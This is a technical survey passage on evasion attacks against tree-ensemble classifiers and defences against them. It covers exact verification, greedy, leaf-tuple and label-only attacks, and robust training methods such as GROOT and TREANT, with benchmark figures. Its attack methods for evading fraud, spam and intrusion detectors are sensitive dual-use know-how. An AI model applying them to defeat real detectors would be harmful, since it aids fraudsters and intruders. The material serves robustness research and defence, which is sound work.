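The shortcut for checking pairs of leaves depends on the L-infinity limit, because the set of allowed changes is then also a box. Wang and colleagues point out that the shortcut fails for other norms. In the two-tree example, an attacker with an L1 limit of 1 can reach tree A's +2 leaf by raising x₁ to 3, or tree B's +1.5 leaf by raising x₂ to 5. The two leaves' boxes also overlap, so every pair passes the check. But reaching both leaves requires a total L1 change of 2, so the attacker can reach a score of only 0.5, although the check would allow 3.5.

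Wang and colleagues solve this by calculating the distance from the input to the overlap of all the boxes in a group, and dropping any combination whose distance exceeds the budget. They tested this on five ensembles of 20 trees with an L1 limit. The exact program took 0.027 to 0.098 seconds per input, and the grouped method took about 0.012. On four datasets, both left the same share of test inputs without a guarantee. On the fifth, the exact program left 8.6% and the grouped method 8.8%. These ensembles were small, so the comparison is weak evidence of the method's speed on hundreds of trees.

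The choice of norm matters even for decision stumps, trees with only one test each. In an ensemble of stumps, every feature contributes to the score separately:

| Norm | Finding the strongest attack on stumps |
|---|---|
| L-infinity | Easy: pick the best allowed value of each feature |
| L0 | Easy: change the features that move the score most |
| L1, L2 and other Lp norms with finite p above 0 | NP-complete |

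*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) gave the exact method for L-infinity, and Wang and colleagues gave the one for L0. In L1 or L2, crossing each threshold uses some of the allowed distance and changes the score, so the attacker has to choose which thresholds to cross. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer faced the same knapsack problem. Wang and colleagues use a similar solution, dynamic programming with rounded distances. They always round in the attacker's favour, so the guarantee remains valid. On the five datasets, this was 40 to 120 times faster than the exact program, and the bound was almost as tight.

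Their L0 tests show that training against one norm may give little protection against another. They trained ensembles of 20 stumps to resist L-infinity changes, then let an attacker change a single feature by any amount. The ensembles misclassified 26% of the images of 2s and 6s, 96% of the breast cancer records and all of the diabetes records, including those they got wrong without an attack.

### Searching the most promising leaves first

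Merging groups wastes a lot of work on combinations that could never produce the highest score. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presented Veritas, a program that explores the most promising combinations first.

Veritas builds a combination of leaves by choosing one from each tree in turn. It scores each partial combination by adding the values of the leaves chosen so far to the highest compatible leaf value in each remaining tree, so the score is never lower than the total of any complete combination that extends it. At every step, Veritas extends the partial combination with the highest score. Once a complete combination has the highest score, no other can have a higher total, so the search stops.

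Suppose the attacker in the two-tree example can raise or lower each feature by up to 1. If Veritas starts with tree A, the +2 leaf has an estimate of 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, and the −1 leaf has an estimate of −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. Veritas extends the +2 leaf and gets a complete combination with a score of 3.5. It never has to evaluate the combinations that begin with −1.

If the search runs out of time, the highest remaining estimate is still a valid upper bound. Veritas can also give less weight to the estimates for the remaining trees, so that it completes some combinations early. These may not be the best, but each corresponds to a real input. The user therefore gets both an upper and a lower bound, along with an evading instance if the search has found one.

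Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with Chen and colleagues' method on MNIST, using 50 trees for each digit. They ran 1,260 searches for the minimum distance, each with ten bound calculations limited to 10 seconds. Veritas reached the older method's best bound faster in 98% of the calculations, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%. It proved that its distance was exact in 99% of the searches. However, the two methods usually guaranteed the same distance, and Veritas guaranteed a larger one in only 15.5% of the searches.

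Veritas also accepts rules about which changes are allowed. Devos and colleagues trained an ensemble to predict a YouTube video's views from the words in its title and description, then searched for the few extra words that would raise the prediction most, which is essentially a good word attack on a tree ensemble. For a video described by the words "epic" and "challenge", adding "album", "video" and "remix" raised the predicted views by almost five orders of magnitude.

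### Exact verification since 2025

The 2016 program is still in use. Gerlach and colleagues ran it on a free solver to verify their models. Verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the dataset, and the time rose steeply with the depth and number of trees. Random forests generally took about ten times as long to verify as boosted trees, but the two also differed in size, so the type of ensemble may not be the only cause.

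Researchers have also adapted the program to search for faults anywhere in feature space, not just around a given input. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) look for glitches, where the output jumps one way and then back as a single feature rises slightly. A fraud detector with a glitch might flag payments of $100 and $102 but pass one of $101. The size of a glitch is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer points. Their program uses three linked copies of the threshold and leaf variables, one for each point. They prove that deciding whether a glitch above a given size exists is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4.

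A glitch is stronger evidence of a fault than a small evasion distance, because every classifier has inputs close to its boundary. On the sensor benchmark ijcnn1, Chandra and colleagues checked about 2,200 test inputs and found 258 where a tiny change altered the label. The training data near 35 of these contained both labels, so a boundary there was expected. The training examples near another 137 all had the same label, and the remaining 86 had too few neighbours to judge. Only 34 of the test inputs had a glitch nearby. Three cancer specialists confirmed that one glitch in a breast cancer model was an anomaly. The predicted risk dropped and then rose again as a measure of cell deformity increased slightly.

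Chandra and colleagues contrast glitches with sensitivity. A model is sensitive to a chosen set of features if changing those features by any amount can alter its decision. This definition fits the case of a fraudster who fully controls some fields of a record and cannot change the others.

The mixed-integer program was also much faster at finding glitches than a logic solver given the same problem. On an ordinary diabetes model, it averaged 0.78 seconds per feature, compared with 1,149 seconds for the logic solver. On ijcnn1, the logic solver timed out on all 22 features. Finding the largest glitch in a whole model was harder, and on several models the mixed-integer program had not finished after 5,000 seconds.

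## Fast and label-only attacks on tree ensembles

The exact search can take hours per input because it has to prove that no smaller change exists. An attacker only needs a change small enough to be useful, so faster attacks skip the proof. They may return a larger change than necessary, or find nothing even when an evading instance exists. A defender can easily mistake that failure for robustness.

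### Changing one feature at a time

Besides the exact program, Kantchelian and colleagues proposed a greedy search. It considers every change to a single feature, makes the one that moves the score furthest towards the other label, and repeats until the label changes. The aim is to keep the number of changed features (the L0 norm) small, however far each one moves.

Scoring the candidates is the slow part. An ensemble of 1,000 trees with 15 tests each has up to 15,000 thresholds to cross, so running every candidate through every tree would take up to 15 million tree evaluations per step. Symbolic prediction instead goes through each tree once, tracking which features would have to change to reach each branch and abandoning any branch that requires changing more than one. At each leaf it reaches, it records the feature, the values that lead there, and how far the leaf would move the tree's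 output. Adding up these output changes across the trees for each feature and value gives the effect of every single-feature change.

In the two-tree example, the input (2, 4) scores −3, and the attacker wants a positive score. Symbolic prediction records three changes:

| Tree | Change | Effect on the tree's output |
|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ rises to 3 or more | +3 (from −1 to +2) |
| B | x₁ rises to 4 or more | +3 (from −2 to +1) |
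| B | x₂ rises to 5 or more | +3.5 (from −2 to +1.5) |

Raising x₁ to 4 changes the output of both trees and increases the score by 6, while raising x₂ to 5 increases it by only 3.5. The greedy search therefore raises x₁ and stops at (4, 4), a distance of 2 from the original. The point (2, 5) also evades the ensemble, at half the distance. The two points are equally good under the L0 norm because each changes one feature.

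The search can also miss features that work only in combination. If reaching a leaf requires changing two features, and neither change helps by itself, symbolic prediction never records that leaf.

The running times that Kantchelian and colleagues derive differ by a factor roughly proportional to the number of trees, although they call the saving exponential. This speedup let them generate more than 11 million altered images for training. They also used the greedy search's results as a starting point for the exact solver on the model that the solver could not finish.

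### Moving from leaf to leaf

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, approach the problem from the other side of the boundary. Their leaf-tuple attack starts with an input that already evades the ensemble and brings it closer to the original:

1. Add random noise to the original until the label changes, then use binary search to move the noisy point back towards the boundary.
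2. Note the leaf that the point reaches in each tree. The boxes of these leaves overlap in a smaller box, and the attack moves to the point of that box nearest the original.
3. List the possible combinations that replace the leaf of one tree and still give the wrong label.
4. Move to the combination nearest the original, and stop when none is nearer than the current one.

Suppose this attack starts at (4, 4), where the greedy search stopped, and measures L2 distance. The point reaches tree A's +2 leaf and tree B's +1 leaf. Replacing tree B's leaf with +1.5 lets x₁ fall to 3 but requires x₂ to rise to 5, which shortens the distance from 2 to 1.41. Replacing tree A's leaf with −1 then lets x₁ return to 2. The attack ends at (2, 5), the nearest evading point.

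Each step is fast because only one leaf changes, so the attack can update the score without running the model again. It also considers only the trees whose boxes keep the point from moving closer. On MNIST, with 400 relevant trees, it considered about 368 combinations per step and took about 159 steps.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a search that crosses one threshold at a time. On MNIST its average L2 change was 0.229, compared with 0.108 for the leaf-tuple attack without its random restarts. A broader search, which could jump to any leaf of any tree and change the leaves chosen in the other trees to fit, reached 0.081 but took 23 times as long.

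These are the average L-infinity changes for ordinary boosted trees, using the best of 20 starting points, with features scaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Data | Exact minimum | Leaf-tuple attack | Exact time | Attack time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.013 s | 0.001 s |
| MNIST, all digits | 0.014 | 0.029 | 375 s | 0.24 s |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.013 | 0.028 | 15 min | 0.37 s |
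| Covtype (forest cover) | 0.028 | 0.032 | 10 min | 0.038 s |
| HIGGS | 0.004 | 0.004 | 52 min | 0.036 s |

The attack was about 87,000 times faster than the exact program on HIGGS, but its changes were about twice the minimum size on the two image datasets. Except for breast cancer, the exact program's averages cover 50 inputs and the attack's cover 500. On random forests, the attack's average change was at most 17% above the minimum on each of nine datasets.

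The attack misses a closer point when reaching it would require replacing several leaves at once. On HIGGS, without the random restarts, the typical result differed from the exact solution in 23 of 300 trees. Zhang and colleagues estimated that moving from that result to the exact solution would have required replacing about 8 leaves in a single step.

### Attacks that see only labels

The leaf-tuple attack requires the full model. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, designed an attack for someone who can only make membership queries. A label gives no hint of how close an input is to the boundary, so they search over directions instead of inputs. For a direction θ, let

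D(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which x⁰ + λθ/‖θ‖ gets a different label

The attacker can measure D(θ) by stepping in that direction until the label changes, then using binary search to locate the change more precisely. This distance usually varies gradually with the direction, even for trees, although the label itself changes abruptly. The attacker tilts θ slightly in 20 random ways, measures how much each tilt changes the distance, and turns θ towards the tilts that shorten it.

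In the two-tree example, an input evades the ensemble if x₁ is at least 4 or x₂ is at least 5. From (2, 4), the boundary is 1 away straight up and 2 away straight to the right. Between these directions, the distance rises to 2.24 at the corner (4, 5). A search that starts nearly to the right settles at (4, 4), because turning upwards would at first lengthen the distance. The proof that the attack converges guarantees only that it approaches a point where small turns no longer shorten the distance, and it requires D to vary more smoothly than it may for trees.

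Cheng and colleagues attacked boosted trees trained on HIGGS and reduced the average L2 change from 0.35 after about 4,200 queries per input to 0.17 after 29,600. Extra queries helped less on MNIST, where the average fell from 0.61 after 5,100 queries to 0.55 after 32,200. They present this as the first evidence that boosted trees are vulnerable, although Kantchelian and colleagues had shown this vulnerability two years earlier for an attacker who has the full model.

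A later version, *Sign-OPT* (2019), needs far fewer queries because it checks only whether a small change in direction shortens the distance to the decision boundary. The attacker submits the point at the old distance in the new direction. If its label differs from the original input's, the boundary is closer in that direction, so one query replaces a binary search.

Label-only attacks make larger changes to the input because they have less information than attacks that use scores. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on boosted trees for all ten digits, Sign-OPT's average L-infinity change was 14 times the exact minimum. HopSkipJump, another label-only attack, averaged 8 times the minimum, while Andriushchenko and Hein's Cube attack, which also uses scores, averaged 4 times.

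Weak attacks can distort comparisons between models as well. On the same digits, the exact distance was about 19 times as large for boosted trees trained to resist attacks as for ordinary ones. The ratio was 10 when measured with the leaf-tuple attack and less than 3 with Sign-OPT. Relying on Sign-OPT would therefore have hidden most of the benefit of that training.

### Attacking many inputs

Testing a model, or training it on attacked inputs, can require thousands of attacks on the same ensemble. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues found in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) that these attacks keep changing the same features. They generated 10,000 evading instances for MNIST and 10,000 for a web spam dataset. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the instances.

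Their method first runs full attacks on a small batch of inputs and counts how often each feature changes. Later attacks can change only the 5% of features that changed most often. The other features keep each input's values, so the method can delete every test on them, along with the branches the input can no longer reach. The exact program or Veritas then searches the smaller trees.

Any evading instance found in the smaller trees also evades the full ensemble, because the fixed features lead to the same branches in both. A search that finds nothing only rules out evading instances that leave the fixed features unchanged. If the program fixes x₂ at 4 in the two-tree example, the only way to evade is to raise x₁ to 4. An attacker who can change each feature by at most 1.5 can't do this, so the search finds nothing, even though raising x₂ to 5 would work.

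To limit such misses, Cascioli and colleagues compare the restricted and full searches on small samples. If a statistical test cannot show that the miss rate is below a chosen limit, they expand the set to 10%, 20%, 30% and finally 40% of the features. They also offer a mixed mode, which runs the restricted search with a short time limit, then runs the full search if the restricted one finds nothing. This mode finds an evading instance whenever the full search would.

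In experiments, the restricted and mixed methods were on average 7.7 times, and up to 35 times, faster than the original attacks. The mixed method should save the least time on a robust model, where most restricted searches fail and the full search has to run anyway.

### When a zero slope looks like robustness

An attacker who can see scores but not the model may try to estimate the gradient. An attack called ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, changes one feature at a time by a small step t and computes

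slope of feature j ≈ [loss(x + t eⱼ) − loss(x)] / t

where eⱼ is a change of one unit in feature j alone. On a step function, this estimate is usually zero. Raising either feature by 0.01 in the two-tree example leaves the score at −3, so both slopes come out as zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how misleading this can be on four cybersecurity datasets. They scaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1 and averaged the accuracy over L-infinity limits from 0 to 0.3. They compared ZOO with HopSkipJump and with Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that increase the loss. For boosted trees, they reported:

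| Data | Accuracy without attack | Average under ZOO | Average under HopSkipJump | Average under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing web addresses | 98.1% | 98.0% | 65.3% | 36.2% |
| UNSW-NB15 (network intrusion) | 97.4% | 88.6% | 80.6% | 29.9% |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | 99.8% | 97.3% | 51.6% | 46.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.4% | 43.8% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives ZOO's result as 97% to 99% on all four datasets, which contradicts its own figure for UNSW-NB15. Across five random seeds, the gap between ZOO and Square Attack averaged 53 to 58 percentage points, depending on the dataset. On the phishing data, ZOO made 980 queries per input at each limit and Square Attack made 150, so ZOO did not fail for lack of queries.

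Random forests showed the same problem to a lesser degree. On the phishing data, the forest's average accuracy was 91.5% under ZOO and 79.3% under Square Attack. The boosted trees therefore appear more robust than the forest under ZOO but far less robust under Square Attack. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute the difference to averaging, which makes a forest's score smoother. A forest is still a step function, but it can have so many thresholds that even a small change in the input often crosses one.

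All these attacks could change each feature independently, for example raising a packet count without raising the byte count, so some of the evading records may be impossible to produce with real traffic.

Some designers treat the zero gradients of tree models as a defence. In *SHIELD-IDS*, Zaman and Shahzad (2026) added two boosted-tree models to an intrusion detector partly because gradient attacks get little information from them. They tested the detector with a gradient attack on its neural network and a ZOO attack on its random forest, but did not directly attack the boosted trees or the combined vote. In one comparison on attacked data, the full system was 84.5% accurate, while an undefended SVM was 86.5% accurate. The SVM's other figures match those of a classifier that gives every record the same label.

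### Telling a failed attack from a robust model

When an attack fails, a tester can first raise the limit on changes far beyond the range of interest. With a high enough limit, an attacker can turn any input into a copy of one from the other class, so if accuracy stays high, the attack is faulty. The limit of 0.3 in Rajhans and Khawarey's tests was too low for this check, since a robust model could also have produced a flat accuracy curve up to that point.

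If almost all of the estimated slopes are zero, the attack had almost nothing to guide its changes to the input, and more queries of the same kind may not help. On the phishing data, Rajhans and Khawarey raised the number of queries per estimate from 6 to 48 and, in a separate test, the number of steps from 20 to 200. Neither increase changed the boosted trees' average accuracy under ZOO.

A tester should therefore include attacks that do not depend on slopes. Rajhans and Khawarey recommend Square Attack as the main test for tree ensembles and advise reporting the result of the strongest attack. Counting an input as robust only if every attack fails on it is stricter, because different attacks may succeed on different inputs. An attack that does not depend on slopes can still be weak. On UNSW-NB15, the random forest's average accuracy was 84.4% under HopSkipJump but 18.4% under Square Attack.

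Only a lower bound on the evasion distance can prove robustness. A tester with the full model can compute one and also run a fast attack, which gives an upper bound. On Covtype, Chen and colleagues' method gave an average lower bound of 0.021 and the leaf-tuple attack gave an upper bound of 0.032. Computing both took a little over four seconds per input. If the two bounds are far apart, the tester can run the exact program on a few inputs to find out which bound is loose.

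## Training decision trees and ensembles to resist evasion

A defender can use a fast attack to produce training data. Kantchelian and colleagues did this with their greedy search, which changes one feature at a time, and called the method adversarial boosting.

### Adversarial boosting

Boosting adds trees one by one, so Kantchelian and colleagues attacked the ensemble built so far before fitting each new tree. For each of their 11,876 training images of 2s and 6s, the search changed up to 28 pixels to push the score as far as possible towards the wrong label. They chose 28, the number of pixels along the image's diagonal, because changing so few pixels cannot make a 2 look like a 6 to a person. They fitted the next tree to the original and altered images, all correctly labelled, then discarded the altered images and made new ones. Each tree trained on at most 24,000 images, but training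 used more than 11 million altered images over 1,000 rounds.

As described earlier, the new ensemble was harder to evade than the ordinary one by changing a few pixels, but easier to evade when changes were measured by L1, L2 or L-infinity distance. The losses are better established than the gain, because the distances measured on the new ensemble are only upper limits on the smallest change that evades it, which can prove that robustness fell but not that it rose.

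The losses most likely come from training with an L0 budget, which counts a changed pixel once, whether it changes by 1% of its range or by 100%. Training therefore favoured spreading the ensemble's evidence over many pixels, but did not favour keeping its thresholds away from the pixel values in real images. An attacker who changes many pixels slightly can then cross many thresholds. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) suggest another cause in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*. The first trees stay in the final ensemble unchanged, although they were never trained on the attacks from later rounds. A neural network avoids this problem because all its weights keep adapting during training.

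In the opposite mismatch, the stumps that Wang and colleagues trained against L-infinity changes gave little protection against an attacker who could change one feature by any amount. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) concludes from adversarial boosting that the attack assumed in training must closely match the one expected in use.

Robustness under one norm can guarantee robustness under another. The L-infinity size of a change never exceeds its L2 or L1 size, so a model that withstands every L-infinity change of up to 0.1 also withstands every L1 or L2 change of up to 0.1. It may still fail when a single feature changes by 0.2.

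### Scoring a split by its worst case

An ordinary tree-growing program tries every feature and threshold, picks the split that best separates the classes, and repeats this on each side. The distance between the training points and the threshold does not affect its choice. Chen and colleagues instead score each split as if an attacker had already moved the points.

Suppose one feature takes the values 1 and 2 in two legitimate inputs, and 2.2 and 3 in two malicious ones. A threshold of 2.1 separates the classes perfectly. But if an attacker can change the feature by 0.2, the inputs at 2 and 2.2 can both cross the threshold, so the split may misclassify two of the four. A threshold of 1.5 misclassifies the legitimate input at 2, but no input can cross it, so it makes one error with or without an attack.

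Every classifier makes at least one error in the worst case here, because the attacker can move both 2 and 2.2 to 2.1, where they must receive the same label.

Tree-growing programs usually compare splits by a measure of how mixed each side is. One common choice is the Gini impurity, which for shares p₀ and p₁ of the two classes is

G = 1 − p₀² − p₁²

It is 0 when a side contains only one class and 0.5 when it contains equal numbers of both. The score of a split is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by the number of points on each, and lower is better:

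| Threshold | Score without attack | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An ordinary program chooses 2.1 and a robust one chooses 1.5.

The worst case is harder to find with more data. Each point close enough to the split to cross it can end up on either side, so 20 such points allow more than a million arrangements. For Gini impurity and information gain, a similar measure, the attacker tries to send the same share of each class to the left, because the split then gives no information about the label. Chen and colleagues search for the arrangement closest to this.

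Boosted trees use a different score, which measures how much a split reduces the loss. For these, Chen and colleagues check only four arrangements and take the worst: no point moves, all the movable points go left, all go right, or all switch sides. This adds little to the training time, but it can make a split look safer than it is, because an attack that moves only some of the points may do more damage.

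### What robust splitting achieved

Chen and colleagues built the method into XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, and measured exact L-infinity distances for five two-class tasks. Each feature ranged from 0 to 1.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Average distance, ordinary | Average distance, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.201 | 0.406 |
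| Diabetes | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| cod-rna (genetic sequences) | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| ijcnn1 (sensor data) | 98.0% | 95.9% | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| MNIST 2 and 6 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |

Robustness improved most on the digits, where adversarial boosting had lowered L-infinity robustness, and accuracy barely fell. The comparison does not show why adversarial boosting failed, because the new method changed both the assumed measure of the attacker's changes and the stage at which trees learn about attacks. On cod-rna, accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points while the average distance rose by only 0.02. Training there had assumed changes of up to 0.2, far more than the distance it achieved. On each of the two medical datasets, the higher accuracy comes from two more correctly classified test records.

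Chen and colleagues sometimes needed extra depth to keep robust ensembles accurate, so three of their five robust ensembles had deeper trees than the ordinary ones. Making ordinary trees shallower did not have the same effect as robust splitting, since in their tests on MNIST, ordinary ensembles were much easier to evade than robust ones at every depth they tried.

Their single trees show that L-infinity training may do little against an attacker who can alter one feature freely. On ionosphere, a set of radar records, the average minimum distance for the robust tree was 0.358 in L1, L2 and L-infinity. A change can have the same size in all three norms only if it affects a single feature, so the smallest evasion almost always altered just one. Evading the ordinary tree required a smaller change. Its averages were 0.127 in L1 and 0.096 in L-infinity, so the smallest L-infinity change sometimes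 altered several features.

### Attackers with rules and budgets

Limiting every feature to the same amount of change suits pixels better than payment records. A fraudster can divide a payment into smaller ones but cannot make an account older. TREANT, which Calzavara and colleagues published in 2020, lets the defender describe such attackers with rules. As Vos and Verwer explain, each rule specifies when a feature can change, by how much and at what cost, and the attacker has a total budget. If adding a word costs 1, removing one costs 3 and the budget is 5, the attacker can add five words, or remove one and add two.

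Before training, TREANT lists the possible attacks, which takes time exponential in the number of rules. It then uses a numerical solver to choose splits that minimise the worst-case loss. A safeguard prevents added depth from making the tree less robust.

Vos and Verwer designed GROOT to be faster. For each feature, the defender can rule out changes, allow them in only one direction, or set separate limits on increases and decreases. GROOT does not have a total budget, so the attacker can use the full limit on every feature. It also replaces the search for the worst arrangement with a formula. Suppose a split receives N₀ legitimate and N₁ malicious points, of which L₀ and L₁ are certain to go left. If the attacker sends y more legitimate and x more malicious points to the left, the damage is greatest when

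(L₀ + y) / N₀ = (L₁ + x) / N₁

For the threshold of 2.1 in the example, L₀ is 1, L₁ is 0, and both N₀ and N₁ are 2. If the two points near the threshold switch sides, then y = 0 and x = 1, and both shares are one half. GROOT finds the solution nearest to the points' original positions and rounds it to whole numbers. The time this takes does not depend on how many points can move.

GROOT also tries more thresholds than an ordinary tree-training program. For a value of 3.3 that an attacker can change by up to 0.2, it tests 3.1, 3.3 and 3.5, because the attacker can move the point across only those thresholds that lie between 3.1 and 3.5.

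In spam and fraud detection, the defender can specify that attackers can move only malicious inputs. This changes the best split in the example to a threshold of 2.1, which now makes no errors without an attack and at most one under attack. A threshold of 1.5 makes one error with or without an attack. The defender also sets ρ, the share of movable points that they expect an attacker to move. A lower ρ favours accuracy on unaltered inputs.

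*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2021) applies a similar idea to boosted trees and random forests. The defender estimates how hard it is to raise or lower each feature, and the program uses these estimates to decide which training points could cross a threshold. Training then gives up accuracy mainly to guard against easy changes. As with Dekel and colleagues' feature values, the protection depends on whether the estimates are right.

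### Exact losses and whole-tree searches

A split can have a good worst-case score and still combine badly with the rest of an ensemble. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* therefore trains each new stump or tree against the worst case for the whole ensemble. For stumps, it computes this worst case with the exact L-infinity method described earlier, which handles each feature separately.

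Adding a stump on feature j doesn't change the worst cases for the other features, so the program only has to recompute how the attacker would change feature j. For a given threshold, the total worst-case loss is a convex function of the stump's two output values, so the program can find the best pair. It tries thresholds just beyond how far the attacker can move each training point and keeps the best stump. Each added stump is therefore the best possible one for the current ensemble, although a different sequence of stumps might give a better final result.

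For deeper trees, Andriushchenko and Hein use the simplest bound from verification, which sums the worst reachable leaf value in each tree. This bound never underestimates the effect of a possible attack, but training on it may also guard against attacks that no single input could carry out.

With this method, boosted trees had an error of 12.5% on MNIST when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3 of its range. The error was 23.2% on images of clothing with a limit of 0.1, and 74.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a limit of 8 of 255 levels. Guessing would give an error of 90% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. The paper describes the trees' results as competitive with those of the provably robust convolutional networks of 2019.

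Other methods change how the tree is chosen. A greedy algorithm fixes the first split before evaluating the second, so it may reject a split that is useful only in combination with a later one. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) instead searches for the best whole tree of a set depth. Finding an optimal tree is NP-complete even without an attacker, so the search is practical only for small trees and moderate amounts of data. *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* (Guo et al., 2022) returns to greedy training with a method called FPRDT, which chooses splits by the number of worst-case errors instead of an impurity score.

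The methods differ in what they minimise and in how training time grows with the number of training points, n:

| Method | What training minimises | How well it handles the worst case | Growth of training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust splitting for boosted trees | Loss of each split | Estimate from four arrangements | About as for ordinary boosting |
| TREANT | Loss under the attacker's rules | Lists all attacks | n², and exponential in the number of rules |
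| GROOT | Gini impurity of each split | Formula, rounded to whole points | n log n |
| Robust boosted stumps | Loss of the ensemble | Exact | n² |
| Robust boosted trees | Loss of the ensemble | Guaranteed upper bound | n² |
| Optimal robust trees | Errors of the whole tree | Exact if the search finishes | Exponential in the worst case |
| FPRDT | Worst-case errors | Greedy, split by split | n log n |

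The third column is about training only. Whatever method produced a single tree, a defender can quickly compute its exact robust accuracy.

### Comparisons on shared data

Vos and Verwer trained single trees with at most four levels of tests on 14 datasets, and let the attacker change every feature by up to 0.1. These are some of the robust accuracies, with the averages over all 14:

| Data | Ordinary tree | Robust splitting | GROOT | TREANT |
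|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 34.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Spambase | 34.0% | 84.3% | 87.4% | 83.7% |
| Parkinson's disease | 17.4% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 82.1% |
| Diabetes | 72.0% | 72.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Sonar | 4.9% | 33.6% | 43.2% | 50.0% |
| Average of 14 | 56% | 75% | 77% | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from using any robust method at all. The choice between them mattered less, and many of the differences are within the variation between test runs. GROOT trained about 100 times faster than TREANT. (Vos and Verwer had to modify TREANT so that the attacker could use each rule only once per feature, because it performed poorly without this change.)

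Robust accuracy should be compared with the score of a tree that gives every input the same label. Such a tree cannot be evaded, and with two classes it scores at least 50% if it chooses the more common one. None of the methods beat that figure on the sonar data.

Gerlach and colleagues compared whole ensembles in 2025. As described earlier, they chose a separate L-infinity limit for each dataset by attacking an ordinary forest. Each cell gives the median accuracy without an attack, then under attack:

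| Data | Limit | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | Forest with robust splitting | Robust boosted stumps | Boosted trees with robust splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.05 | 97 / 86% | 97 / 86% | 95 / 88% | 94 / 83% | 95 / 87% |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 92 / 83% | 94 / 92% | 94 / 88% | 92 / 90% | 91 / 80% |
| German credit | 0.06 | 73 / 70% | 70 / 69% | 74 / 71% | 73 / 72% | 73 / 70% |
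| Adult | 0.0033 | 85 / 84% | 85 / 84% | 85 / 85% | 85 / 85% | 85 / 85% |
| Malware | 0.007 | 58 / 41% | 59 / 58% | 60 / 57% | 60 / 60% | 59 / 46% |
| Fraud | 0.00015 | 77 / 10% | 77 / 76% | 76 / 73% | 78 / 78% | 74 / 41% |

On the fraud data, robust training removed almost all of the damage without reducing accuracy. Because the limit on changes was only 0.00015, this result suggests that the ordinary forest's thresholds were needlessly close to real records and that training only had to move them slightly. A real fraudster may be able to change a payment by far more, and the table has no results for larger changes. On the malware data, even the best result is only ten points above the 50% baseline.

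Robust training made little difference on Wine, German credit and Adult. Gerlach and colleagues tuned the settings of every model, including the ordinary forests, for accuracy both with and without an attack. On some data, this tuning was nearly as effective as robust training. They also warn that a model can gain robust accuracy by mostly predicting the common class, and suspect that some of their ordinary boosted ensembles did this on the fraud data.

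They could not explain why boosted trees with robust splitting did so poorly. Earlier results for this method were much better, but they came from other datasets, allowed larger changes to the inputs and were reported as average distances. An average distance can rise considerably even if many inputs still need only a small change to evade the classifier.

The robust stumps did best on the malware and fraud data but were slow to train. On the fraud data, they took 2,823 seconds, compared with 2.5 for the GROOT forest and 0.3 for the ordinary forest. TREANT took between 539 and 2,905 seconds on the three smallest datasets. On the larger ones, it did not finish within the 48-hour limit for training, tuning and verification. The comparison did not include FPRDT or optimal robust trees.

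### Ensembles designed for easy verification

A defender who tunes a model for robustness has to verify every candidate as well as train it. Gerlach and colleagues found that the two kinds of robust forest trained quickly but took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. The robust stumps took about ten times longer to train than to verify.

Calzavara and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, restrict the ensemble so that verification is fast. If an attacker can change each feature by up to e, they require thresholds on the same feature in different trees to be more than 2e apart. The attacker can move a feature only within a range of width 2e, so each feature can affect at most one tree during an attack. The attacker can therefore reach the worst leaf of every tree at once, and adding up the worst leaves gives the exact answer instead of only a bound,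 as it does for ordinary ensembles. The hardness proof for tree ensembles does not apply because it relies on many trees testing the same variables at the same threshold.

Suppose two trees test the same feature, one at 1 and the other at 3, and the limit is 1.5. The thresholds are 2 apart, but the rule requires more than 3, so one of them would have to be moved or dropped.

The restriction becomes severe as the limit grows. If a feature runs from 0 to 1 and can change by 0.1, thresholds from different trees must be more than 0.2 apart, so at most five trees can use that feature. A large ensemble then needs many informative features. The limit for the fraud data is small enough that thousands of trees can use each feature.

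### Single small trees and sets of alternatives

Defenders sometimes prefer one small tree to an ensemble because people can read it. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2026), Hsu, Chen and colleagues argue that such models are inherently easy to evade. They analyse rule lists, chains of if-then rules that amount to one-sided trees. If the first rule labels an input legitimate whenever a certain yes/no feature is present, an attacker can get any malicious input past the list by adding that feature.

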